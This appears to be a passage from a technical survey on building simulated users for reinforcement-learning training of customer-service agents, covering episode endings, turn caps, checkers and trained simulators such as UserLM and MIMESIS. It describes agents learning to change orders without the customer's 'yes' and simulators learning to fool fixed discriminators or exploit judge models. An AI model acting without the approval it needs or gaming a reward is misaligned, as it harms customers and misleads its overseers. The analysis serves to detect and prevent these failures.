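Some scenarios have many more steps than an exchange. Teja and colleagues built 500 travel workflows that take 11 to 38 steps, with instructions of about 929 words. For example, the user tries to book a hotel for Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday, and then books a train for whichever day worked, or a taxi if every train is full. The simulator succeeds only if it makes every request in the right order and stops when it has finished.

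The ReUST method has the simulator write a private note before each message. The note lists the current task, what happened in the last turn, the options already tried, the options left and the next action. The simulator writes the note and the message in the same call, so the method generates more text but makes no extra calls.

With the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, ReUST raised the success rate from 72.6% to 93.2%. A free-text summary reached 80.0%. A structured record that omitted the result of the last attempt reached 35.0%, because in about half the runs the simulator booked a taxi and then kept asking for the other cars on its list. ReUST lowered the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model from 25.2% to 16.8%, so it may not help with small simulators.

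The agent's style mattered almost as much. The ordinary simulator succeeded 62.8% of the time when the agent reported only which booking had succeeded or failed, and 92.8% when the agent repeated the details of each attempt. With ReUST, the figures were 96.0% and 94.2%. Without such notes, an agent in training may therefore earn more reward for repeating details simply because this reminds the simulator where it is in the task.

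### Checking each message

A second model can check each of the simulator's messages before the agent sees it. *SWE-DIVE* (2026), a test for coding agents, sends the checker's feedback to the simulator, which tries again until the checker approves the message. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), which tests agents that search hospital records, uses one checker on every turn and another on the finished conversation. If the second checker finds a mistake by the simulated user, the conversation restarts, and the turn checker receives a list of the earlier mistakes.

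Checking each of the simulated user's messages can bring only small gains. In the *ARGUS* comparison, it raised the fidelity score by 3.7 points at about twice the cost, and adding a rewriting step lowered the score. The same model wrote and checked the messages, so it may have missed the same things both times. A different model with a record of the user's progress might check them better.

Even an imperfect checker could reduce the bias towards short conversations. If it catches four out of five errors that would spoil a conversation, their rate falls from 2% to 0.4% per turn, and the chance that a correct 15-turn conversation remains unspoiled rises from 74% to 94%.

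### Discard, rerun or keep

Some errors will get through, and the builder has to decide which of those episodes to keep. Keeping an episode makes sense when a real customer could have made the same mistake, such as giving a wrong email address, and the agent had a fair chance to recover. If the simulated user changed the goal or left out something essential, the reward is wrong and the builder should discard the episode. The same applies if the agent succeeded only because of a leak.

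*AutoForge* (2025) uses a judge model during training to find user mistakes that lead to failure, so that the training code can mask them out. The judge compares the conversation with the user's intent and looks for false information, details outside the intent, and questions the user should have answered. However, the judge isn't prompted to check whether a mistake caused the failure, so it may also flag errors the agent could have recovered from.

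Discarding episodes with simulator errors can bias training toward tasks that need only short conversations. If the simulator has a 2% chance of error on each turn, discarding removes 26% of 15-turn conversations but only 10% of 5-turn ones. Rerunning the discarded episodes until they are error-free restores the original mix, and takes an average of 1.35 attempts for each clean 15-turn conversation.

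A more serious problem arises when the agent causes the user's errors. Discarding those episodes means the agent is never penalised for confusing people, which might matter with real customers too.

Removing only the episodes that fail because of a user error is worse still. Suppose an agent asks a vague question in 100 episodes, and the simulated user makes an error in 50 of them. In 25 the user leaks the answer and the agent succeeds, and in the other 25 the user ruins the task. The agent succeeds in 30 of the 50 episodes without errors, or 60%. Discarding only the 25 ruined episodes leaves 55 successes out of 75, or 73%, so the vague question looks better than a clear one that succeeds 60% of the time. Discarding the leaks as well lowers the rate to 60%.

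The judge should therefore check both successful and failed episodes, without seeing the reward. The training code should then recompute each group's average from the remaining episodes. Recording the discard rate for each task and conversation length is also useful, since a rising rate may mean that the agent has started to confuse its users.

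## Deciding when a conversation ends

The scoring code checks the database once, at the end of the episode. If the conversation stops one tool call too soon, an agent that did everything right gets the same zero as an agent that misunderstood the customer.

### Who can end an episode

In τ-bench, the simulated customer ends the conversation by writing a stop token, a fixed string such as the word STOP between hash signs, and the program closes the episode as soon as it appears. In τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues gave the customer three such tokens, for when the goal is met, when the agent transfers the customer to someone else, and when the scenario doesn't contain enough information to continue.

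Agents can also effectively end a conversation by transferring the customer to a human. Shim and colleagues found that the number of transfers depends heavily on how the customer behaves. In 240 τ-bench conversations with each kind of customer, GPT-4.1-mini made 17 transfers when customers were cooperative, 58 when they asked for unavailable services and 87 when they were impatient. Shim and colleagues removed the transfer tool from their main experiments, along with the eight tasks in which a transfer was the right answer.

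Each way of ending an episode rewards something slightly different:

| What ends the episode | What earns the reward | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated user's stop token | Having the right database by the time the user is satisfied | The user leaves before the agent acts, or never leaves |
| The agent, by finishing or transferring | Completing the requests it has heard so far | It leaves before the user raises a second request |
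| A turn cap | Finishing within the limit | Necessary questions become expensive |
| A program that stops on success | Reaching the right database at any moment | The agent never practises reporting the result |

Letting the agent end the conversation is especially risky in tasks where the correct outcome is no change, because the agent can earn full reward by ending it immediately. For a shop, the customer should normally decide when to end the conversation, as real customers do. A turn cap can stop conversations that would otherwise never end, and a checker can overrule a customer who leaves too soon.

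### The customer who says yes and leaves

The retail rules require the customer to say an explicit "yes" before the agent makes any change, so most successful conversations include a moment when the customer has nothing left to say but the agent has not yet made the change. Simulated customers sometimes end the conversation at that moment.

Kantharuban and Mueller give an example with a customer called Yusuf, who wants a new delivery address on an order and a green speaker instead of the one he chose. The agent lists both changes and asks him to approve them with a single "yes", which he does. It updates the address, tells him so, and then asks him to confirm the speaker again. Yusuf replies with only "yes" and the stop token. The program closes the episode before the agent can change the speaker, and the attempt fails.

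Kantharuban and Mueller reasonably blame the simulator, but the agent also contributed to the failure. It had approval for both changes after the first "yes" and would have succeeded if it had made them together.

The same fault appears in transcripts from two other groups. In one from Barres and colleagues, the simulated customer confirms a change to an order, writes "Please proceed. Thank you!" and stops. In one from Shim and colleagues, the simulated customer does the same while booking a flight from Dallas to Newark.

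The τ²-bench audit may have undercounted these endings. In the airline conversation that Barres and colleagues use to illustrate a missing constraint, the customer also asks the agent to search for flights and ends the conversation in the same message. In the telecom conversations that ended prematurely, the customer instead wrote the transfer token before the agent had called the transfer tool. This spoiled the episode only when the task required a transfer.

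Conversations probably end too early in part because of how the guidelines are worded. The guidelines tell the simulated customer to stop once the goal is satisfied, but a retail customer can't see the database. After saying "yes", it has done everything in its instructions, and a language model can easily mistake that for a completed task.

### The customer who never leaves

A simulated customer can also make the opposite mistake and keep talking after it has everything it wanted. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* measured how often simulators ended ordinary chatbot conversations with the required token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 21.8% of conversations, GPT-5.6-Sol in 49.8% and Qwen3.5-9B in 91.1%. These figures include conversations that ended too early, so a higher one is not necessarily better. Qwen3.5-9B conveyed only 79.2% of its sub-goals on average,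 so it must have ended some conversations too early.

The agent's instructions can keep a conversation going after it should have ended. Shim and colleagues told their booking agent to respond to thanks by asking whether the customer needed anything else. A polite simulator may answer that question with more thanks, which prompts the agent to ask again.

If the scoring code checks the database whenever the conversation ends, extra turns of thanks and goodbyes after the task is done don't change the reward, although they still cost money. If it treats every conversation that reaches the turn limit as a failure, a correct exchange followed by ten rounds of thanks gets zero reward. Even when the reward is right, GRPO gives every turn in the episode the same advantage, so a success reinforces the agent's repeated goodbyes along with its useful work.

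### What two lost episodes do to a group

Suppose the agent handles four of eight attempts correctly, so the correct episodes have an advantage of +1 and the others −1.

Now suppose the customer cuts off two of the correct episodes just before the agent acts. Only two of the eight now earn a reward, which changes the advantages as follows:

| Episodes | Advantage without early stops | Advantage with two early stops |
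|---|---|---|
| Two correct, completed | +1 | +1.73 |
| Two correct, cut off | +1 | −0.58 |
| Four incorrect | −1 | −0.58 |

Training now makes the agent's behaviour in the two interrupted episodes less likely, exactly as if the agent had chosen the wrong keyboard. It also penalises the real mistakes less than before.

If the interruptions are random, correct behaviour still gets a higher advantage on average. The four correct episodes average (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58)/4, or about +0.58, compared with −0.58 for the incorrect ones. The gap has shrunk from 2 to 1.15, so the agent should still learn, but from a weaker and noisier signal. If the customer cuts off all four correct episodes, every reward is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

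But early stops are unlikely to be random, because they tend to follow a request for confirmation. Suppose the two interrupted agents asked for a "yes" and the two that succeeded changed the order without asking. Either approach can pass the state check, so training would give +1.73 for breaking the shop's rule and −0.58 for following it.

### Habits an agent might learn

The size of the incentive depends on when customers leave. Barres and colleagues found three premature endings in 50 retail conversations, so a 5% risk at each "yes" is plausible. An agent that makes two changes and confirms each one separately would then avoid an early ending in 0.95², or about 90%, of conversations. Asking for one "yes" to cover both would raise this to 95%, and never asking would raise it to 100%.

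But a simulated customer with another request has a reason to stay. If customers can leave only at their last "yes", they stay 95% of the time whether the agent confirms requests separately or together, so combining confirmations gains nothing. Skipping confirmation helps the agent whether or not customers can leave before their last "yes", so it is the most worrying habit.

None of these papers trained one agent with early stops and another without them, so the link between early stops and any learned habit is an inference:

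| Possible habit | Why early stops would encourage it | What researchers have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the database before the customer agrees | The change is safe if the customer leaves | Bao and colleagues saw this increase after training, but they didn't test early stops as a cause |
| Asking for one "yes" to cover several changes | There are fewer points at which the customer might leave | Nothing in training |
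| Getting approval while the customer still has another request | The customer has a reason to stay | Nothing in training |
| Asking fewer questions and hurrying | Fewer turns give the customer fewer chances to leave | MUA-RL's conversations grew longer during training, which counts against a strong effect |

The lack of any penalty for an unconfirmed change is enough to explain Bao and colleagues' result, and early stops would add to the incentive to make changes without confirmation.

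Bundling changes can be useful, for example when the shop allows only one exchange per order. It becomes a problem when the agent combines unrelated changes in one long message that a real customer might approve without reading properly.

A penalty for making changes without a recorded "yes" would directly discourage the first habit. But the customer might still leave after agreeing, so the penalty alone could give the agent no reliable way to succeed, and the way the conversation ends needs fixing as well.

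### Keeping the customer until the outcome is known

The cheapest remedy is a clearer instruction. Barres and colleagues tell the customer to continue until the task is complete, but don't explain what counts as complete in a shop. A builder could add something like this:

> After you agree to a change, wait for the agent to tell you that it has been made or can't be made. A promise to make it later is not enough. End the conversation only when you know the outcome of every request you have made. Send the stop token by itself, never with an answer, a request or a confirmation.

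The condition depends on what the agent reports, because that is all a retail customer can know. If the agent falsely says it has made the exchange, the customer should end the conversation and the state check should give a score of zero. The guideline also covers only requests the customer has made, so Yusuf Rossi doesn't have to mention his fallback if his preferred keyboard is in stock.

Some scenarios can give the customer a more definite test of whether the problem is solved. In one of τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the customer can check the phone's status bar and considers the problem solved when it shows a signal.

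Instructions alone won't prevent every early stop. Shim and colleagues used the original τ-bench prompt, which requires the stop token to be sent "as a standalone message without anything else", but their simulated customer still approved a flight and sent the token in the same message. The τ²-bench guidelines no longer include this requirement.

A program can enforce the rule without another model. If the stop token arrives with other text, the program deletes the token and delivers the text to the agent. Yusuf's "yes" would then reach the agent, which could change the speaker and report back. A harmless ending such as "thanks, that works" would add one exchange. The same approach would work for transfers. In retail, the agent has to call the transfer tool before sending a fixed announcement, so the program could ignore the customer's transfer token until that announcement appears.

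Shim and colleagues use a language model for this job, which they call an ending verifier. It works as follows:

1. The simulated customer writes a message containing the stop token.
2. The verifier receives the conversation so far and the new message, and decides whether the customer really means to leave.
3. If the answer is yes, the episode ends.
4. If the answer is no, the program removes the token and the conversation continues.

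The verifier's prompt contains two rules. A message that includes "please go ahead" never ends the conversation. Otherwise, the conversation is over only if the customer is simply thanking the agent or leaving in anger. If any question or instruction remains, the conversation should continue.

These rules would catch the examples above. "Please proceed. Thank you!" contains thanks, but also an instruction. The rules work less well for a customer such as Ivan Hernandez, who decides to keep his order after learning that he can't have a gift-card refund. "Leave it as it is, then" expresses neither thanks nor anger, so the verifier might keep him in the conversation. That mistake usually adds only one turn, whereas accepting an early stop can ruin the episode, so a strict verifier makes sense. It also adds fairly little computation, because it runs only when the customer tries to leave.

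### Rewarding the simulator for stopping at the right time

A builder who trains the simulator can make the ending part of its reward. UserLM-2.0, the fine-tuned simulator from *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, receives a termination reward with three possible values:

- +0.2 if it ends the conversation after conveying every sub-goal in its earlier messages
- −0.2 if it ends the conversation before conveying them all
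- 0 if it never ends the conversation

The full reward is

r = r_quality × ( r_coverage + r_naturalness + r_termination )

Here r_quality is 1 if the conversation passes some basic checks and 0 otherwise, r_coverage is the share of sub-goals conveyed, and r_naturalness is 1 if the user's messages pass as human and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a simulator has five sub-goals and passes both the quality and naturalness checks. If it conveys all five and then stops, it earns 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2. If it conveys all five and never stops, it earns 2.0. If it conveys only four, it earns 1.6 for stopping and 1.8 for continuing until the cap. To maximize its reward, it should therefore continue while any sub-goal remains and stop once it has conveyed them all. The sub-goals must appear in messages before the one that ends the conversation, so it can't earn the 0.2 bonus by stating its last sub-goal and stopping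 in the same message.

UserLM-2.0 ended 82.8% of its test conversations itself, compared with 32.6% for a version trained without the termination reward. With the reward, 46.2% of conversations met all the paper's criteria, compared with 18.1% without it, although one of those criteria was ending with the token.

This reward would not prevent the "yes" problem in a shop, because it depends on what the user has said, not on what the agent has done. A customer who has already stated every requirement would earn the +0.2 for writing "yes" and stopping. For customer service, the positive reward should also require the agent to have reported the outcome of each request. Fallbacks that the conversation never triggered shouldn't count as missing.

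### Setting a turn cap

Even with a good stopping rule, some conversations will keep repeating without finishing, so conversations also need a cap on length. The cap should be high enough that a competent agent with a slow customer rarely reaches it.

A step cap that is ample for one agent can restrict another. Shim and colleagues allowed 30 agent steps, where a step is either a tool call or a message. With cooperative τ-bench customers, GPT-4.1-mini used about 14 steps on average and ran out of steps in 1% of conversations, rising to 7% with impatient customers. The weaker GPT-4.1-nano ran out in 14% of conversations with cooperative customers and 31% with those who went off on tangents.

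Allowing more steps doesn't always help. Shim and colleagues raised the limit to 50 for their two weakest agents on the MultiWOZ booking tasks, and some scores rose while others fell. Qwen3-30B still succeeded in only 34.6% of conversations with tangents, compared with 47.8% of those with cooperative customers, so the tangents evidently caused problems beyond using up steps.

A sensible way to choose the cap is to run a capable agent with the slowest personas and a very high limit, and measure how long its successful conversations take. If 99% finish within 24 steps, a cap of 35 or 40 leaves some room for a less efficient agent early in training. The builder should check again during training because conversations can get longer. In MUA-RL, their average length grew to within ten turns of the cap.

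If the cap counts total steps, looking up an order uses as much of the limit as asking a question, which may discourage the agent from checking the stock. Separate limits on messages and tool calls avoid that trade-off. Some clinical training penalizes every turn, which is a stronger measure because each question lowers the reward even in short conversations.

When a conversation reaches the cap, the scoring code should normally check the database as it stands. The agent then earns the reward for a completed exchange, even one followed by repeated thanks, but not for an unfinished one. Tasks where the correct result is no change still need their second test, because otherwise stalling until the cap would count as success.

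Some unfinished conversations aren't the agent's fault. Kantharuban and Mueller describe an airline customer who kept asking for prices until the conversation hit the cap, and they blame the test program for the failure. A builder might exclude such an episode after reviewing it, but excluding every conversation that reaches the cap would be a mistake, because an agent that repeats the same question until the cap would never be penalized.

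It isn't obvious whether the agent should know the turn limit. Shim and colleagues told their MultiWOZ agent that the conversation would end after 16 turns. Knowing the limit helps the agent plan, but in training it could also teach the agent to rush as the limit approaches, even when a real customer would be happy to continue. If the limit is high enough that only conversations that have already gone wrong reach it, leaving it out of the prompt is probably safer.

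### What to count during training

The average reward can't show whether endings are distorting what the agent learns. These counts can:

- **How episodes end.** Record the share that end with each token, a transfer or the cap, separately for each persona. A rise in transfers may mean that the agent has found an easy way out of difficult conversations.
- **Stop tokens sent with other text.** Count how many arrive with a "yes" or a request, and how many the program or verifier removes.
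- **Approved changes that never happen.** Separate the cases in which the episode ended from those in which the agent had another turn and didn't act. In one of Kantharuban and Mueller's transcripts, a customer confirms a new address and the agent keeps asking for more confirmation, which is the agent's fault.
- **Changes without a "yes".** Compare this rate with the untrained agent's. It should not rise as the reward rises.
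- **Changes covered by each "yes".** An increase could be sensible, as with a combined exchange, so someone should read a sample of the messages.
- **User messages after the last database change.** One or two are normal. A growing number suggests that the customer isn't leaving.

The builder can also measure the effect of these endings directly by taking a sample of failed episodes that ended on a "yes", removing the stop token, and letting the same version of the agent continue from that point. If 30 out of 100 then succeed, about 30% of the failures in that sample came from the ending rather than the agent's work.

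## Training a model to play the user

Developers train assistant models to give complete, clear and helpful answers. Customers, however, usually type as little as they can, leaving out details and adding them later. Developers can prompt an assistant model to imitate such a customer, but its training makes it more likely to write complete, clear messages.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested how well prompted models stay in the user's role. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A person who wanted to know the answer wouldn't have one to give, but GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer in 61% of conversations. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker assistant, did so in only 20%, so a model that is better as an assistant can be worse at playing the user. Although the prompts asked for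 brief messages and occasional typos, an AI-text detector gave the prompted models' opening messages an average probability of 0 to 3% of being human-written, compared with 90% for real users' messages.

Newer models still reveal too much too early when prompted to play the user. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, real users conveyed 56% of their sub-goals in the first message, while two prompted models conveyed 70 to 77%. Several groups have therefore trained models specifically to play the user.

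### Predicting a real person's next message

An ordinary assistant learns from chat logs by predicting the assistant's side of the conversation. Naous and colleagues reversed the roles to train UserLM-8B:

1. They took 343,951 English conversations from WildChat, after removing near-duplicates.
2. GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out the details.
3. The model received the summary and the conversation so far, and had to predict the person's next message. After the assistant's last reply, it had to predict a marker that ends the conversation. A conversation with three user messages therefore provided four training examples.

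Training minimises

L = − Σ log P_sim( u(t+1) | z, h(t), a(t) )

The symbols are the same as in the earlier formula for the simulated user, except that z is now the summary and u(t+1) is the person's actual next message. The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the real messages.

The simulator needs a summary to steer it towards a task, but the summary has to be vague, because the simulator simply repeats the text of a fully detailed one. Naous and colleagues also found that training worked better when it started from a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to be an assistant.

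UserLM-8B stayed in the user's role in 94% of the multiple-choice conversations, and the detector gave its messages an 80% chance of being human. Naous and colleagues used it to test GPT-4o as an assistant on 65 maths and programming tasks, with ten conversations per task. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did.

The UserLM-8B paper describes the lower score as more realistic, but no people attempted the same tasks for comparison. UserLM-8B also conveyed less of the necessary information than models prompted to play the user, and it added its own demands more often than GPT-4o (43.8% against 1.1%). In some programming tasks, for example, it told the assistant not to use Python's built-in min and max functions. These behaviors may account for part of the drop in score.

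The vague summary, which leaves UserLM-8B to fill in the rest, seems a more likely cause of its straying than the assistant. UserLM-8B kept to its original question 95% of the time when an assistant suggested a different topic. In the later tests of *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, UserLM-8B conveyed only 64% of its sub-goals on average, and 31% of its messages conveyed none.

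### Rewarding realism and staying on task

UserLM-2.0 starts with the same kind of imitation, using Llama 3.1 8B, and then practises whole conversations with an assistant. GRPO compares eight conversations for each task. The other three parts of its reward, besides the termination bonus, work like this:

- **Coverage:** A judge model has the detailed list of sub-goals, but the simulator sees only the vague summary, so it can't score well by copying its instructions.
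- **Quality:** The simulator fails if it copies the summary, repeats itself or starts writing the assistant's replies.
- **Naturalness:** The simulator passes if a small classifier, called a discriminator, gives its messages at least an even chance of coming from a real person.

Without the naturalness reward, the simulator could get full coverage by putting everything into its first message. But when the discriminator stayed fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. The training program for UserLM-2.0 therefore retrains the discriminator every 25 steps on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. Half of this data relates to the latest 25 steps and half to earlier ones, so that methods that fooled earlier versions of the discriminator don't start working again.

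The paper compares this with other ways of rewarding naturalness. A conversation passes the naturalness test if it fools at least one of three detectors. It is valid if it also passes the quality checks, conveys at least 80% of its sub-goals and ends with the marker.

| Naturalness reward | Passed naturalness test | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 7.8% |
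| Judge model rates realism from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Judge model tries to pick the real conversation | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Discriminator retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 46.2% |

The other three naturalness rewards all did worse than no naturalness reward. With the judge models, messages eventually grew to up to 400 words.

The best earlier simulator, SFTUser-14B, produced valid conversations 14.1% of the time. Prompted models ranged from 0.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 6.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol, while 80.2% of real conversations were valid. The prompted models mostly failed on naturalness and on ending the conversation. GPT-5.6-Luna conveyed nearly as many of its sub-goals as UserLM-2.0 (86% versus 88%) and passed the quality checks more often. For a builder who doesn't mind polished prose, the gap between prompted models and UserLM-2.0 would be much smaller.

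Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of UserLM-2.0's lead, because the model already scored 27.8% after imitation training. The gain from reinforcement learning came mainly from staying on task and ending conversations properly. However, it also made the messages easier to recognise as simulated on the strictest test, which uses a discriminator trained to spot that particular simulator. The average probability of being human fell from 25.3% to 9.4%, compared with 96.4% for real users.

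Long tasks remain difficult for user simulators. With seven sub-goals, only 12.6% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, though no earlier simulator reached 1%. The paper didn't use UserLM-2.0 to train an assistant, so the simulator's value for that purpose is unknown.

### Adding thoughts and difficult behaviour

*MIMESIS*, a project at Meta, trains a simulator and then tests whether agents learn more from it. The simulator has versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters, both based on Qwen3.5. Its training has three stages:

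1. **Real conversations.** The model learns to predict the next human message, as UserLM-8B did, using 21.2 million examples from 62 collections.
2. **Reported thoughts.** A dataset called ThoughtTrace contains 2,155 conversations in which people explained why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. The model learns to write a private thought like these before each message. The agent sees only the message.
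3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model practises 23 existing tasks in simulating people, plus a new one that teaches 13 realistic behaviours.

Training on reported thoughts repairs some of the damage from the first stage. Chat logs contain no reasoning, so a model that imitates them learns to answer without reasoning. On one simulation task, the original 9-billion-parameter model wrote a median of 540 words of reasoning and scored 60.7. After training on messages alone, it wrote 56 words and scored 25.7. Reinforcement learning raised the score only to 36.0, but a version that had also trained on reported thoughts reached 63.0.

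GPT-5.6 found the 13 behaviours by marking instances of uncooperative behaviour in ThoughtTrace and merging similar ones. The examples below show what each behaviour might look like in Yusuf's exchange.

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Hidden criteria | He rejects a keyboard as too loud, having never mentioned noise |
| Shifting goalposts | He asks for free delivery once the agent has found the right model |
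| Not answering questions | He ignores a question about size |
| Insisting on the impossible | He keeps asking for the keyboard that is out of stock |
| Blaming the agent for an omission | He doesn't mention Google Home, then complains about the thermostat |
| Switching goals | He drops the exchange to ask about an old refund |
| Stacking constraints | He rules out each alternative with a new restriction |
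| False premise | He says the agent has already promised him a discount |
| Impatience without information | He writes "still wrong, hurry up" |
| Abandoning a request | He loses interest before the exchange is settled |
| Self-contradiction | He asks for a full-size keyboard, then says he wanted a small one |
| Overloading | He makes ten requests in one message |
| Belittling the agent | He says any competent clerk could manage this |

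Hidden criteria made up about 41% of the examples that GPT-5.6 found. ThoughtTrace records people using chatbots, so a shop's customers may behave differently.

The simulator practises these behaviours in customer-support scenarios with an agent whose weights stay fixed. Each scenario assigns one behaviour, except for a third of them, which assign none. The behaviour has to fit the facts. For example, an impossible request must conflict with a stated policy, and the user can withhold only information that it has. A judge model scores each conversation:

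r = ( 2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c ) / 5

Here e measures whether the behaviour appears, p whether it comes at a suitable moment, n whether the conversation is natural, and c whether the user stays consistent with the task. The program halves the reward if the simulator announces the behaviour instead of acting it out. The 9-billion-parameter model made such announcements in 41% of conversations at first, but had largely stopped after 50 steps. It also stayed cooperative when the scenario assigned no difficult behaviour.

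Consistency counts for only a tenth of the reward, so a simulator that ignored its scenario but did everything else perfectly could still score 0.9. This is risky if the simulator is later used in training with a state check.

### What agents learned from MIMESIS

The 9-billion-parameter simulator, now frozen, then played the user while a Qwen3-8B agent trained for 100 steps in five environments, including travel planning, persuasion and τ-bench tasks. The tests added three new environments and used nine simulated users that were absent from the agent's training. Five were prompted models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and four were fine-tuned simulators.

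One version of the training added coaching. After each conversation, a coaching model reads what the agent said, the simulator's private thought and its next message, then writes a short note on how the agent could have done better. If the agent offered to exchange the thermostat first, the note might point out that Yusuf wanted both exchanges together. A copy of the agent then rereads the agent's original message with the note in its context, and the training code gives each token a weight:

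w = σ( 5 × [ log π( token | history, note ) − log π( token | history ) ] )

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the note raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the weight is 0.88. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the weight is 0.03. Training then reinforces each token in proportion to its weight, alongside the usual GRPO update. The agent therefore gets guidance on individual tokens, even when every attempt in a group earns the same reward. The agent doesn't need the notes or thoughts after training.

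The table averages results over the nine test users. The overall score is the paper's own aggregate of the eight environments, and the last two columns show individual environments.

| Agent training | Overall | τ-bench | FunctionGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.49 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| GRPO with GPT-5.5 as the user | 26.10 | 14.1 | 6.3 |
| InfoPO with MIMESIS | 26.65 | 15.5 | 7.7 |
| GRPO with MIMESIS | 29.54 | 15.6 | 20.5 |
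| GRPO with MIMESIS and coaching | 31.09 | 14.3 | 17.0 |

Replacing GPT-5.5 with MIMESIS raised the overall score by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and coaching raised it further, with all nine test users. This is good evidence that the agent hadn't merely learned the quirks of the simulator it trained with.

The evidence is weaker for customer service. The τ-bench score rose by only 1.4 points when MIMESIS replaced GPT-5.5, with gains for five test users, no change for two and losses for two. Coaching removed most of that gain. The FunctionGym score, by contrast, more than tripled. The paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so the small τ-bench differences could be noise. All nine test users were language models, so the results don't show how the agents would do with people.

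A model prompted to play the user can also refuse the role. In the tests, Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in the persuasion tasks, so every agent scored zero on them.

### Other training goals

UserLM-R1 is another simulator that reasons before it replies. Its developers trained it with several rewards to model how people reason. *MIMESIS* describes it as a strategic simulator and notes it has already served as the user in reinforcement learning for task agents.

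The simulator in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* learns to evaluate the assistant as well as talk to it. Before each message, it writes a private assessment of the last reply, including whether the assistant followed its instructions, and a rating from 1 to 5. The average rating over the conversation can serve as the assistant's reward, without a separate judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, not users, supplied the ratings in the training data by inferring them from chat logs. But on 909 other conversations that people had rated, the 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.38, compared with 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size.

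The paper used this simulator to train an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters, then checked the assistant's answers against lists of requirements. The assistant met 28.8% of the requirements before training and 41.4% afterwards. Training with a prompted simulator and a separate judge gave 39.8% and took more than twice as much computation. Training with a prompted simulator that supplied its own ratings gave 40.5%, so fine-tuning the simulator added less than one percentage point.

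Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train a simulator to pass as one particular person. A judge model reads that person's earlier messages, then compares their real reply with the simulated one. It gives a score s from 1, if the real reply seems more likely to be theirs, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

r = ( min(s, 5) − 1 ) / 6

The cap at 5 gives the simulator no extra reward for seeming much more human than the real person, which in early experiments was a sign that it was exploiting the judge.

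Wang and colleagues recruited 360 people to pick the real reply from pairs containing one real and one simulated reply. For chatbot conversations, participants picked the simulated reply 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a simulator rewarded for matching the content of the real reply. On Reddit discussions, the two rewards did about equally well. The study didn't train an agent with either simulator.

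This success seems to conflict with UserLM-2.0, where judge models made conversations less natural. But Wang and colleagues used a judge with 397 billion parameters instead of 9 billion. They also penalised replies whose length differed too much from that of the real reply, and this penalty alone would have discouraged the 400-word messages. Finally, they trained on single replies, which give a simulator fewer ways to exploit a judge than whole conversations do.

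### When to keep a prompted simulator

Suh and colleagues varied only the simulator and found that fine-tuned simulators produced better assistants, but a prompted simulator is still better in some settings.

A company with no suitable records of its users has reasons to prompt a model to play them instead of training one. It could download UserLM-8B, but that model was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, and those people may not write like customers returning a thermostat. Collecting new conversations takes time, and a simulator trained on them may reproduce private details. A prompted model needs only a scenario, and the company can replace it whenever a better one appears.

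A prompted simulator is also safer when the scenario is strict. In the tests of UserLM-2.0, the simulators received only vague summaries, so its high coverage doesn't show that it would follow a page of constraints and fallbacks. Training a simulator to be realistic can also make it exaggerate a trait. One τ-bench customer wants a cheaper desk lamp and is reluctant to share personal information unless it is absolutely necessary. The person playing this customer asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave identifying details straight away, which is less realistic but lets the task continue. The 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS model kept refusing to give them and asked for a transfer. The agent can't change the order without identifying the customer, so training with this simulator would penalise the agent for following the shop's rules.

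Some simulated users must operate tools as well as talk. UserLM-8B and UserLM-2.0 learned from conversations in which the person could only type, so their training data doesn't show when someone would open a settings menu, check whether a repair had worked or misreport what was on the screen. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* names the shortage of varied data on people working with agents as a main obstacle to training such simulators. General assistant models have usually been trained to call tools, so a builder can have one play the user by giving it a simulated phone and a list of the actions it may take.

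## Choosing the simulator's size, family and budget

A training run can need tens of thousands of conversations, and the simulator has to process its prompt and the conversation so far before writing each message. The price per token is a poor guide to the total cost, because a cheap simulator that ruins many conversations also wastes the computation spent running the agent.

### What the simulated user costs

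Let T be the number of user turns, P the length of the simulator's prompt in tokens, and m the number of tokens that each exchange adds to the conversation. The simulator reads P tokens on its first turn, P + m on its second, P + 2m on its third, and so on. The total is

input tokens per episode = T·P + m·T(T − 1)/2

With T = 10, P = 1,000 and m = 200, this comes to 10,000 + 9,000 = 19,000 input tokens per episode. Tool results don't count, because only the agent sees them. Doubling the number of turns to 20 roughly triples the total, to 58,000. At 10 turns per episode, a run of MUA-RL's size, with 33,000 episodes, needs 627 million input tokens, and a million episodes need 19 billion.

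To convert these figures to dollars, suppose an API charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and each user message is 50 tokens long. One conversation then costs $0.019 for input and $0.0025 for output.

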